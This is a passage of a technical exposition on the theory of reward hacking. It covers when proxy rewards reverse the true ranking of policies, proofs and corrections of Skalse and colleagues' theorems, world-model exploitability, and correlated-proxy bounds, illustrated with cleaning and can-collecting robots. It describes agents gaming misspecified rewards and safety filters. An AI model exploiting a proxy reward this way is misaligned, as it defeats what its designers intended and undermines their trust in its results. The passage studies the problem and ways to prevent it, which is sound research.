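All of these safe proxies become hackable once the robot can act at random. For example, if the proxy is [1, 1, 0], a robot that cleans the attic half the time has a return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a return of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot therefore does better on the proxy even though it does worse on the true reward.

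If the robot can choose its actions at random, it can clean the attic any fraction of the time, so its proxy return can now take every value from 0 to 2. Whatever the kitchen is worth, the robot can raise the proxy return and lower the true one by cleaning the attic a little more often and the kitchen much less often.

A proxy can also reverse the true preference when it is a coarse version of the true reward. In another of Skalse and colleagues' examples, the true reward over positions on a line is a smooth bell curve, and the proxy is a step, high near the middle and low further out. The step never ranks two positions in the wrong order, but it can still rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose that three positions have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. A policy that chooses between the best and worst positions with equal probability has an average true reward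 of 5, while a policy that stays at the second-best position has 4. Their average proxy rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the order is reversed.

So the problem comes from averaging. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work by one of its authors, stresses that functions in general do not behave this way. It compares ReLU, a function that is 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, with tanh, an S-shaped curve that always rises. ReLU ignores all differences between negative numbers, yet it never ranks two numbers in the opposite order to tanh. But if policies can randomise freely, a proxy reward cannot ignore some of the true reward's distinctions between policies without reversing others.

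### The mixing argument

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, which have a memory. Suppose two non-trivial rewards, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable on the set of all such policies.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies that are best under R₁, and among them choose one with the highest return under R₂. If any other policy did better under R₂, it would do worse under R₁, which would be a reversal. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both.
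2. Now let the agent toss a biased coin once, at the start. With probability λ it follows the best policy for ever, and otherwise the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise in a straight line from their lowest value to their highest.
3. Take any policy π. Under R₁ it has the same return as the mixture with some particular λ, which we can call α. Under R₂ it matches the mixture with λ = β. These two numbers give the position of π on each reward's scale from worst to best.
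4. If α is less than β, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under R₁ and a lower one under R₂. That is a reversal. If α is greater than β, the same mixture gives a reversal in the other direction. So α and β must be equal.
5. Every policy therefore has the same position on both scales, and the two rewards are equivalent.

The cleaning robot example fails at step 4. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up the scale of the true reward and at the bottom of the scale of the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The halfway mixture cleans the whole house one time in six and does nothing otherwise. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to this mixture raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.33 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

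The policies in the earlier parts of the theory are stationary, so they choose each action from the present state alone. Such a policy cannot toss a coin once and act on the result from then on. It can only toss again at each step, which leads to different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" keeps going in one direction, whereas an agent that mixes the action probabilities wanders back and forth. The two methods also give very different returns for the can-collecting robot. If it tosses a coin once to decide whether to recharge every time or never, its true return is −1.4 and its proxy return is 7.6. If it tosses a coin each time its battery is low, its true return is 0.7 and its proxy return is 6.9.

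This obstacle can be overcome for the set of all stationary policies. A robot that searches on a low battery about 66 percent of the time has the same visit counts as the robot that tosses a coin once, and so the same returns. Such a match always exists because the visit counts of stationary policies form a convex region, a fact that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also uses. But a designer may care about a smaller policy set, such as policies that rarely act at random, and the matching policy may lie outside it, so those sets need a different proof.

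### The proof for stationary policies

**Theorem 1.** In any environment, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it.

The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable, and at least two but finitely many actions. A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, the set also contains all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues describe the condition informally as having "volume" in the space of policies. The set must contain at least one policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set.

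The can-collecting robot is small enough to picture. Its policy is two numbers, the probability of searching when charged and the probability of searching when low, so the policies fill a square. Its visit counts are four numbers, but they must satisfy two equations:

- visits to the charged state = 1 + 0.9 × (waits + recharges);
- visits to the low state = 0.9 × (all searches).

That leaves two free numbers, so the visit counts also fill a flat two-dimensional region. In general, both spaces have (number of states) × (number of actions − 1) dimensions. The proof has four steps.

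1. On an open set, policies and visit counts determine each other. To recover a policy from its visit counts, divide the count for an action by the total count for its state. This works because every policy in an open set takes every action with some probability and therefore visits every state. It follows, by a standard theorem of topology, that the visit counts of an open set of policies are themselves an open set. A small change to the visit counts in any permitted direction is therefore always available.
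2. A return is a weighted sum of visit counts. Policies with equal return under R₁ therefore lie on straight, parallel contour lines, like those of an evenly sloping hillside. (With more than two dimensions, the lines become flat surfaces.) R₂ has contour lines of its own on the same map.
3. Pick a policy in the open set and draw the contour line of each reward through it. If the lines cross, they divide the surroundings into four wedges, and in one of these R₁ gives a higher return and R₂ a lower one. The open set includes some policies in that wedge, and each forms a reversal with the policy where the lines cross. If the rewards are unhackable, the lines must therefore coincide. The two rewards must also increase in the same direction, since otherwise any step uphill for one would be downhill for the other.
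4. Because the contours are straight and parallel, their direction at one point is their direction everywhere. Two rewards that agree near one policy therefore rank all policies alike, including those far outside the open set.

The fourth step makes the theorem strong. It shows that if the proxy and true rewards rank any policies differently, they also do so near every policy that can be adjusted in all directions. For example, suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to search when its battery is low. Raising its probability of searching from 50 to 51 percent increases its proxy return from 6.90 to 6.94 but reduces its true return from 0.69 to 0.57.

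### Policies that a good learner might produce

**Corollary 1.** Over all stationary policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

This follows from Theorem 1 because the policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set. Hacking might still be avoidable in practice, since no competent learning algorithm would produce many of those policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider two smaller sets. A policy is ε-suboptimal if its return is within ε of the best possible, and δ-deterministic if in every state it takes at least one action with probability at least δ.

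**Corollary 2.** The same result holds on the set of all ε-suboptimal policies, for any ε above 0, and on the set of all δ-deterministic policies, for any δ below 1.

Both sets contain open sets. If a deterministic optimal policy is changed to take a random action with a small enough probability, its return stays within ε of the best and it still takes its original action with probability above δ. Both facts remain true after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* adds that the result also applies to the policies close to some reference policy, so keeping an agent near its reference policy does not rule out reversals.

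The can-collecting robot has several policies whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the maximum. One is always searching, which has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of −8. Another is recharging on 1 percent of the occasions when the battery is low, which has a proxy return of 9.91 and a true return of −7.75. The proxy and true rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders, but choosing the one the proxy ranks higher lowers the true return by only 0.25. The far greater problem is that both policies are terrible. Corollary 2 does not show this, because it would apply equally if every policy near the proxy's maximum were excellent.

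### Equivalent rewards can look different

The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' paper misstates the main result, and the error is common. It says that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. Theorem 1 also allows the two to be equivalent. For instance, doubling every number in the true reward gives a proxy that is neither constant nor hackable. The later summary states the result correctly.

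A reward function can also be trivial, giving every policy the same return, without being constant. Suppose that the can-collecting robot receives 0.9 for searching while charged, −1 for recharging, −0.1 for searching while low and 0 for waiting. Every policy then has a return of exactly 0. A robot that always searches, for example, gains 0.9 on the first step and loses 0.1 on every later step, and those losses total 0.9 after discounting. These rewards come from potential shaping, which assigns a value to each state (here 0 for charged and 1 for low) and rewards the agent with 0.9 times the value of the state it enters minus the value of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, these rewards cancel, apart from the value of the starting state, which is 0 here.

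Adding this reward to the true one gives 1.9 for searching while charged, −1 for recharging and −1.1 for searching while low. The result differs from the true reward in three of its four entries but gives every policy the same return, so a designer cannot judge a proxy by comparing it with the true reward entry by entry.

By the mixing argument, if two non-trivial rewards are equivalent, each policy's return lies at the same relative position between the worst and the best under both. The two returns can therefore differ only in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So when policies can randomise freely, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it reproduces the true reward's trade-offs exactly.

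### Wrong models of the world

An agent can go wrong even when its reward is perfect. Many agents plan or train inside a world model, an approximation of how the environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (published in 2026) extends the definition of hackability to this case. Two transition models, each giving the probability of every next state, are exploitable relative to a policy set and a task if the ranking of some two policies in the set strictly reverses between the models under the same reward.

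Suppose that a rescue lowers the office manager's reward by only 0.9, so that searching on a low battery is worth 0.1, and that the engineer has the reward right. The engineer trains the robot in a simulator that is wrong about one action in one state. In the simulator, the member of staff who rescues the robot also recharges it, but in the real office the robot begins the next step with a low battery. Recharging on time has a return of 5.26 in both the simulator and the office. Always searching beats this in the simulator, with a return of 5.74, but has a return of only 1.9 in the office.

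Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over to this case. It places the contour lines of two rewards on one map of visit counts, but under two transition models the same policy has two different sets of visit counts, so there is no shared map. The 2026 paper works directly with action probabilities instead. There the contours may curve, but a return is still a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. If the can-collecting robot always searches when charged and searches with probability q when low, its original rewards give

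true return = (100 − 180q) ÷ (19 − 9q),

proxy return = 100 ÷ (19 − 9q).

The proof compares the gradients of the two returns. A return's gradient at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises that return fastest. At any policy where neither gradient is zero, there are three possibilities.

- **The gradients point in different directions, but not opposite ones.** Some small change of policy then raises one return and lowers the other. The policies on either side of this change form a reversal.
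- **The gradients point in opposite directions.** Any step that follows one of them gives a reversal. In the formulas above, the slope of the true return is −2,520 ÷ (19 − 9q)² and that of the proxy is 900 ÷ (19 − 9q)², so every increase in q raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.
- **The gradients point in the same direction.** No reversal appears near this policy.

A pair without reversals must therefore be in the third case throughout the open set. The hard part is to show that the two returns then rank all policies alike, including those outside the open set. An equation between rational functions that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere they are defined, so the gradients point in the same direction at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. Take any two of these policies with the same return under the first model. They are connected by a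 path along which that return stays constant. The path is always perpendicular to the first gradient, and therefore to the second, so the second return also stays constant. Policies that tie under one model therefore tie under the other, and when one return rises, so does the other. Continuity extends the result to policies that never take some actions.

On any policy set that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. This again holds for near-optimal and near-deterministic policies. The proof requires only that returns are rational functions, so it also covers two rewards in one environment, and Theorem 1 follows as a special case.

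The two problems are nevertheless different. The 2026 paper proves that for every exploitable pair of transition models, there is a reward function that is hackable with the original reward on the same policies. This function rewards each action according to how much more often one of the two policies whose ranking reverses takes it than the other. The converse is false because if the true reward function rewards one action in every state and the proxy rewards another, the two are hackable, but no error in the transition model can cause a reversal, since the next state does not affect how much reward the agent can get. An unhackable proxy usually exists on a finite policy set, but using a finite set does not generally protect against a wrong transition model.

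A world model can reverse some preferences even if it predicts accurately, which is how developers usually judge it. However, the paper also proves that the reversals stay small if the model is accurate enough for the length of the horizon.

### Comparison with the omitted-feature theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires diminishing returns and competition for resources. Skalse and colleagues contrast this with their own work, which they say shows that hackability is an issue in arbitrary Markov decision processes. The two theorems reach different conclusions, though this contrast makes Theorem 1 sound like a generalisation of the earlier one.

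| | Omitted-feature theorem | Theorem 1 on hackability |
|---|---|---|
| What the rewards rank | States with continuous features | Policies in a finite Markov decision process |
| Proxies covered | Any that increase in some features and omit at least one | Any that are neither trivial nor equivalent to a non-trivial true reward |
| Main conditions | A shared constraint, the compactness condition and a low enough floor | A policy set that contains an open set |
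| Conclusion | Optimisation brings true utility down to any chosen level | Some two policies have opposite rankings |
| Size of the loss | Unlimited as the floor falls | Possibly tiny |
| Role of the optimiser | Maximises the proxy by assumption | None |

Neither theorem implies the other. The omitted-feature theorem does not cover a proxy that includes every feature with slightly wrong weights, but Theorem 1 shows that it is hackable. Conversely, Theorem 1 cannot establish an unlimited loss, because returns in any one finite process with discounting are bounded.

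In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a reversal almost obviously exists. If a state has spare resources and an omitted feature above its minimum, lowering that feature and raising an included one by a much smaller amount increases the proxy but reduces true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concentrate on showing that an optimiser must keep making such harmful exchanges until the loss exceeds any given level.

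The cleaning robot shows how little a reversal may matter. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0.99]. By Theorem 1, this pair is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, 99.5 percent of the time, gets a higher proxy return than one that always cleans only the kitchen, although its true return is 0.005 lower. No reversal can lower the true return by as much as 0.01, because the proxy never understates a policy's true return by more than that. An agent that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, which is the best possible outcome. If it learns by raising the probability of cleaning each room, its true return never falls along the way, so it never hacks its reward even though the pair is hackable.

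### Strictness, symmetry and narrow tasks

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest that later definitions could ignore preference reversals below a certain size, or weight each reversal by the probability that it comes up during training.

Their main concern is that the definition is symmetric. It counts a reversal even if no agent would ever have found the policy with the lower proxy return and higher true return. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Solving it would be worth far more to people than clean dishes and would earn less from a dishwashing reward, so the two rewards are hackable. But someone who ends up with clean dishes and an unsolved climate problem has lost nothing they had before. Hackability is more worrying when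 the better policy is simple, because an agent may find it early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as optimisation continues.

Skalse and colleagues considered two ways to make the definition asymmetric. The first counts only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises. This changes nothing, because putting the two policies in any reversal in order of increasing proxy return already gives such a sequence. The second considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, but reversals still occur among these (Corollary 2).

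Despite these reservations, Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, even when the task is narrow. If the true reward expresses those values, a simple reward for one job is a proxy for it, and they write that the two "will invariably be hackable". Since encoding broad values may be intractable, they suggest that other approaches could be more promising, such as imitating demonstrations, maximising reward subject to explicit constraints, and using quantilizers, which choose at random among options that score well instead of taking the one that scores best.

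"Invariably" is too strong, because hackability is relative to an environment. For example, a machine with a single state might only be able to wash dishes or stand idle. Its policy is a single number, the probability of washing, and any non-trivial reward favours either more washing or less. If clean dishes are good on balance, a reward for washing dishes alone ranks the machine's policies exactly as the full range of human values does. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent with many options, because two rewards can then differ on many trade-offs. Even so, Theorem 1 does not distinguish a narrow reward that would lead to disaster from one like [1, 1, 0.99]. It shows that a designer cannot assume there are no reversals, and so needs some other reason to think that a narrow reward is safe.

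Skalse and colleagues expect learned rewards to be hackable too. They recommend using such rewards to train policies in a controlled setting, then validating those policies before deployment. This is a much weaker requirement than unhackability, because it concerns only the policies that someone might deploy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the definition to a set of two policies, the reference policy and the one produced by optimising their repaired reward. The optimised policy has at least as high a repaired return as the reference policy because it maximises that reward, and their guarantee establishes the same for the true return. The two rewards are therefore unhackable relative to that set, even if they rank many other pairs of policies in opposite orders.

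## Sets of policies on which a safe proxy exists

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with Theorem 1, because that theorem applies only to policy sets with volume, and a set of two policies, like any finite set, has none. In a finite Markov decision process, one important finite set is the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

The can-collecting robot has three deterministic policies that behave differently. (A robot that waits when charged never has a low battery, so its plan for a low battery makes no difference.) The manager's true penalty for a rescue is 2. The table shows what happens if the engineer's proxy includes a rescue penalty of the wrong size.

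| Penalty for a rescue | Always wait | Search when charged, recharge when low | Always search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true reward) | 0 | 5.3 | −8 |
| 1.11 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 0 (original proxy) | 0 | 5.3 | 10 |

Any penalty above 10/9 (about 1.11) ranks the three policies correctly, so the engineer can underestimate the penalty by more than 40 percent without causing a reversal. At exactly 10/9, always searching ties with always waiting. The proxy is then neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but it is still unhackable on these three policies. With any smaller penalty, the proxy ranks always searching above always waiting, which reverses the true preference.

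### Turning the reward until two policies tie

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists for finite policy sets in general.

**Theorem 2 (original form).** For any environment, any reward function R₁ and any finite policy set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it.

If R₁ is trivial, any non-trivial reward will do. Otherwise, the proof has three steps.

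1. Change R₁ gradually into −R₁, which reverses every strict preference, along a path that avoids all trivial rewards.
2. Each policy's return changes continuously along the path, so a strict preference cannot reverse without first becoming a tie.
3. The set has finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a first point at which a strict preference becomes a tie. Stop there and call the reward R₂. No preference has reversed yet, at least one has disappeared, and R₂ is not trivial because the path avoids trivial rewards.

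If policies are plotted by their visit counts, this means rotating the reward's contour lines until one line passes through two policies that were previously on different lines. The third step fails for a set with volume, because the set contains pairs of policies whose returns are arbitrarily close. There is therefore no first tie, and even the smallest rotation reverses some preferences.

### Three policies on a line

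Theorem 2 is false as originally stated. A counterexample uses three robots. The first searches and recharges, the second always searches, and the third, from the previous section, searches on a low battery about 66 percent of the time. The third robot's visit counts are exactly halfway between those of the other two, so its return under any reward is the average of theirs. If any two of the robots tie, all three do. A reward can therefore only rank them in the true order, in the opposite order or all equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The R₂ in the theorem must be none of these, so it does not exist for this set of policies.

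*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies the missing condition, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The original proof assumes that two different visit counts place two independent constraints on a trivial reward, but they place only one, that their returns be equal. The rewards that satisfy a single constraint form a hyperplane between R₁ and −R₁, and every path from one to the other must cross it. Three policies whose visit counts are not on one line place two constraints, and a path can then go around the trivial rewards.

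The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight, and the condition is easy to meet with three or more policies. But two policies always lie on a line, so the corrected theorem never applies to a set of two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' result on two policies therefore means that the repaired and true rewards agree on which policy is better, unless one of the rewards gives both policies the same score.

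World models have no such guarantee on finite sets. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns 1 at every step whatever the next state is, another always earns 0, and a third earns an amount in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies the same way. No interesting unexploitable pair exists, but only because errors in the model are harmless here.

### Simplifications

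An unhackable proxy can turn strict preferences into ties and ties into strict preferences. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a proxy that only turns strict preferences into ties. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on a policy set if three conditions hold.

- If one policy has a higher return than another under R₁, its return under R₂ is at least as high as the other's.
- If two policies tie under R₁, they also tie under R₂.
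- At least one pair that does not tie under R₁ ties under R₂.

The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], and it is a simplification of that reward. It only counts rooms, so it ties the three single rooms with each other, and likewise the three pairs. The true reward has no ties, so the proxy cannot break any.

As the kitchen's value rises, the proxy remains safe until that value reaches 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom. At exactly 2.5, the proxy is unhackable but no longer a simplification, because it ranks cleaning those two rooms above cleaning the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them equally. Above 2.5, as in the earlier case of a kitchen worth 3, the proxy reverses a strict preference of the true reward. An engineer therefore needs to know roughly how much the rooms differ in value to tell whether a proxy that ignores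 those differences is safe.

Two simplifications of the same true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. If one simplification ranks policy A strictly above policy B, the true reward does too, so the other simplification ranks A at least as high as B. But two rewards that share a simplification can rank policies in opposite orders, because they can break the simplification's ties in opposite directions.

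### A test for whether a simplification exists

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test that uses two numbers, D and T. D is the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the set's policies differ, so it is 1 if the visit counts all lie on a line and 2 if they lie on a plane. T is the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of policies with *equal* true returns differ.

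**Theorem 3 (restated).** On a finite policy set, a reward has a non-trivial simplification if and only if T ≤ D − 2.

A simplification must preserve every tie, so its return cannot change along any of the T directions, which leaves D − T directions in which it can change. If only one is left, the designer can only multiply the reward by a constant. A positive constant gives an equivalent reward, zero gives a trivial one, and a negative constant reverses the ranking of policies. If at least two are left, the designer can gradually change the reward's direction until another pair of policies ties.

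A true reward is therefore hard to simplify if it already ties many policies that behave in different ways. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that an agent can pass on either side for the same reward. Several groups of policies that differ only in which side they take add just one direction to T.

Corollary 3 covers the case in which no two policies tie, so T is 0. A non-trivial simplification then exists whenever D is at least 2. Skalse and colleagues state the corollary for any set of at least two policies, but it needs the same correction as Theorem 2. If a set contains only two policies and their returns differ, the only simplification ties them and is therefore trivial.

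The test also shows that a reward can have an unhackable proxy but no non-trivial simplification. Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is [1, 1, 1] and any proxy must also assign a value to each room separately. The lists of rooms cleaned can then replace visit counts. They differ in three independent directions, one for each room, so D is 3. The three single rooms tie and differ in two independent directions (attic instead of bedroom, and attic instead of kitchen). The tied pairs of rooms add no new direction, so T is 2. Since T is greater than D − 2, which is 1, no non-trivial simplification exists. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, but it is not a simplification because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen.

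### Four policies and twelve orderings

Skalse and colleagues worked out every case for a small environment with two states, 0 and 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and its action determines the next state. The discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic policies have the following visit counts.

| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Move from 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 |
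|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch every time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows add up to 1.5 times the second row plus 0.5 times the third. The returns satisfy the same equation under every reward, so any three of them determine the fourth. For example, the two "always go" policies can never both have higher returns than the other two. Of the 24 strict orderings of four policies, only 12 are possible.

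The equation also means that the four policies lie in a plane, so D is 2. As a reward's contour lines rotate through a full turn in this plane, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice. This makes 12 ties, with one of the 12 orderings between each tie and the next. Every ordering therefore has exactly two neighbouring ties, which are its only non-trivial simplifications.

Suppose the true rewards for the four actions, in the order of the table's columns, are 0, 3, 2 and 1.2. The returns are then 1 for always going to 0, 1.2 for staying put, 3.3 for always going to 1 and 5 for switching. Lowering the last reward to 1 ties the two worst policies at 1, a simplification that Skalse and colleagues give. Lowering it to 0.8 reverses the order of those two policies. Raising it to 2.33 ties the two best policies at 5. The middle two policies cannot tie while the rest of the order stays the same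 because, by the equation, "always go to 0" would then rank above them.

No two policies tie under the true reward, so T is 0 and the test allows a simplification. After one tie, T is 1 and the test rules out a further simplification. This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' computer calculations, in which any reward that tied three of the policies also tied the fourth. Theorem 3 as they state it gives the wrong answer here because it uses the number of independent visit-count vectors, which is three, instead of the number of independent differences.

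### Infinite sets without volume

Infinite policy sets can also lack volume, and a safe proxy exists on some of these sets but not others. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 10, 4 and 0 and proxy returns of 1, 0 and 0. If the set consists of A and every mixture of B and C, the proxy is a simplification. It ranks A above all the mixtures, as the true reward does, but ties the mixtures, whose true returns range from 0 to 4.

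*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the same work, compares this with the set of all mixtures of any two of the three policies, which form the outline of a triangle. One such mixture, 10 percent A and 90 percent C, has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0.1. B has a true return of 4 and a proxy return of 0, so the proxy reverses the true order of the two. The only simplification on this set is the trivial one. This work does not give a complete characterisation of such sets.

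### Which restrictions a designer could enforce

*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* calls the result for finite sets "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because it comes from making a small change to the true reward. In the can-collecting robot example, which has only three policies, the change can be quite large. But an environment with 20 states and two actions has about a million deterministic policies. If their returns span a range of 20, as the robot's could, at least two policies have returns within 0.00002 of each other, so a tiny error in the reward may reverse their order. The proof also constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designer does not know how to write down.

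Trained networks usually choose actions with some randomness, and even a little can undo the guarantee. The proxy with a rescue penalty of 1.11 was safe on the robot's three deterministic policies. But a robot that always searches when charged, and recharges on 1 percent of the occasions when its battery is low, has a proxy return of 0.10 and a true return of −7.75. The proxy ranks it above a robot that always waits, whose return is 0 under both rewards.

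A large language model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are combinations of text and next word, so the set of policies it can represent may well have no volume. Theorem 1 would then not apply, but a proxy could still be unsafe, as the triangle shows. If some small change to the weights raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, the policies before and after the change form a reversal.

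Designers can enforce some restrictions directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists limits on policies, filters on candidate outputs and checks on software patches, and argues that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty. For example, the can-collecting robot's engineer knows exactly where the proxy is wrong, and so can have the controller prevent the robot from searching on a low battery. The proxy and true returns are then equal for every remaining policy, including random ones.

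*MC-CPO* (2026) applies this kind of restriction to a tutoring system, which cannot choose an action until the student has mastered its prerequisites. The system must give every permitted action some minimum probability, so the set of allowed policies still has volume in the space of policies over permitted actions, and Theorem 1 still applies. The paper measures reward hacking with an index that is high only when the system earns a high return for engagement and violates its teaching constraints, so the index would miss any hacking that stays within those constraints. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint while exploiting a misspecified reward.

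For language models, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to actions that an existing behaviour policy supports. The reward model then does not have to score unfamiliar responses, where its errors are likely to be largest. This addresses the failures of learned rewards described earlier. However, the policy can still combine the supported actions in infinitely many proportions, and the reward model can still be wrong about familiar responses.

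Best-of-N sampling chooses from a finite set, but the set is different each time, and nobody knows its members when designing the reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a version that first discards any output that a learned safety filter rejects. The filter is itself a proxy, and safety hacking occurs when the selected output passes the filter but is unsafe. The risk depends on how often the reference policy produces unsafe outputs that pass the filter, and on how high the learned reward's top scores for those outputs are.

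Of these recent works, only Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper proves that a proxy is unhackable on a restricted policy set. During training, the restriction does not limit what the agent can do, and the guarantee does not cover the policies the agent tries.

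## Definitions that tolerate small or unlikely reversals

Besides restricting the policy set, one can get around Theorem 1 by relaxing the definition of hackability. Under the strict definition, a cleaning robot's proxy is hackable whether it values the kitchen at 0.99 instead of 1 or rewards the robot for leaving every room dirty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that realistic proxies can almost never be unhackable in this strict sense.

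Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a better definition should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Optimising the negative of the true reward, for example, does harm but is hardly reward hacking. The definition should also specify how bad the outcome must be, because a mediocre result is not necessarily reward hacking. Earlier work on robust reinforcement learning allowed a proxy to differ from the true reward by at most some constant in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this limit because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in states that nobody considered.

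### Correlation under a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal across familiar behaviour. A designer who wants shorter commutes might reward autonomous cars for the average speed of traffic, since human drivers have shorter commutes when traffic moves faster. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea with a reference policy.

For a policy π, let μ_π(s, a) be the visit count of action a in state s, multiplied by (1 − discount factor). These values add up to 1, so each is the share of discounted time that the policy spends taking that action in that state. Let A_R(π) be the average of the true reward R weighted by these shares, which equals the true return multiplied by (1 − discount factor), and let A_P(π) be the same average for the proxy P. Let σ_R and σ_P be the standard deviations of R and P over the reference policy's visits.

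**Correlated proxy.** P is an r-correlated proxy if r > 0 and the average of

[(P(s, a) − A_P(π_ref)) ÷ σ_P] × [(R(s, a) − A_R(π_ref)) ÷ σ_R]

over the reference policy's visits is r.

**Hackable proxy.** An r-correlated proxy is hackable if some policy π that maximises A_P has A_R(π) < A_R(π_ref).

The definition compares the reference policy only with policies that maximise the proxy, and ignores reversals between all other pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can therefore use a single inequality to show that their repaired reward is unhackable both in this sense and in the strict sense on their set of two policies.

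A learned reward usually qualifies as a correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on the state-action pairs the reference policy visits is at most ε times the true reward's variance there, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

### A hackable proxy with a correlation of 0.97

Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a cautious reference policy. When charged, it waits or searches with equal probability. When low, it recharges 99 percent of the time and searches otherwise. It spends 34.4 percent of its discounted time waiting, 34.4 percent searching while charged, 30.9 percent recharging and 0.3 percent searching on a low battery. The true reward and the proxy differ only for searching on a low battery, so their correlation under this policy is 0.97. But the proxy is still hackable, because the policy that maximises it always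 searches, which lowers the true return from 3.4 to −8.

The correlation depends on how often the reference policy reveals the error and how large the error is. If the penalty for a rescue were 20 instead of 2, the correlation would be 0.33. If it were 200, the correlation would be −0.03, and the reward would no longer meet the definition of a proxy. If the reference robot never searched on a low battery, the correlation would be exactly 1 whatever the penalty, but the proxy would still be hackable.

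### A lower bound on the true return

High correlation does protect a policy that stays close enough to the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure closeness by the chi-squared divergence between visits:

χ² = sum over all s and a of (μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² ÷ μ_ref(s, a).

**Theorem (Laidlaw and colleagues).** If P is an r-correlated proxy and π never takes an action in a state where the reference policy never takes it, then

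(A_R(π) − A_R(π_ref)) ÷ σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(A_P(π) − A_P(π_ref)) ÷ σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The left side is the gain in true reward, and the right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's visits, and call them R′ and P′.
2. Let D = P′ − rR′, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Over the reference policy's visits, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
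3. Switching from the reference policy to π changes the average of D by the sum of D × (μ_π − μ_ref). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. The average of P′ under π therefore exceeds r times the average of R′ by at most this amount. Rearranging gives the theorem.

A designer can maximise the right side without knowing the true return by maximising A_P(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). The table shows the results for the robot, with averages converted back to returns.

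| Policy | Proxy return | χ² | True return guaranteed by the theorem | Actual true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 3.5 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always search | 10 | 258 | −8.2 | −8 |
| Best policy for the penalised proxy | 5.3 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The penalised optimiser learns to search whenever it is charged, which the reference policy often did safely. It also searches on a low battery 3.3 percent of the time, up from 1 percent, because the proxy rewards this and the penalty limits it without preventing it. Its true return is still close to the maximum of 5.3.

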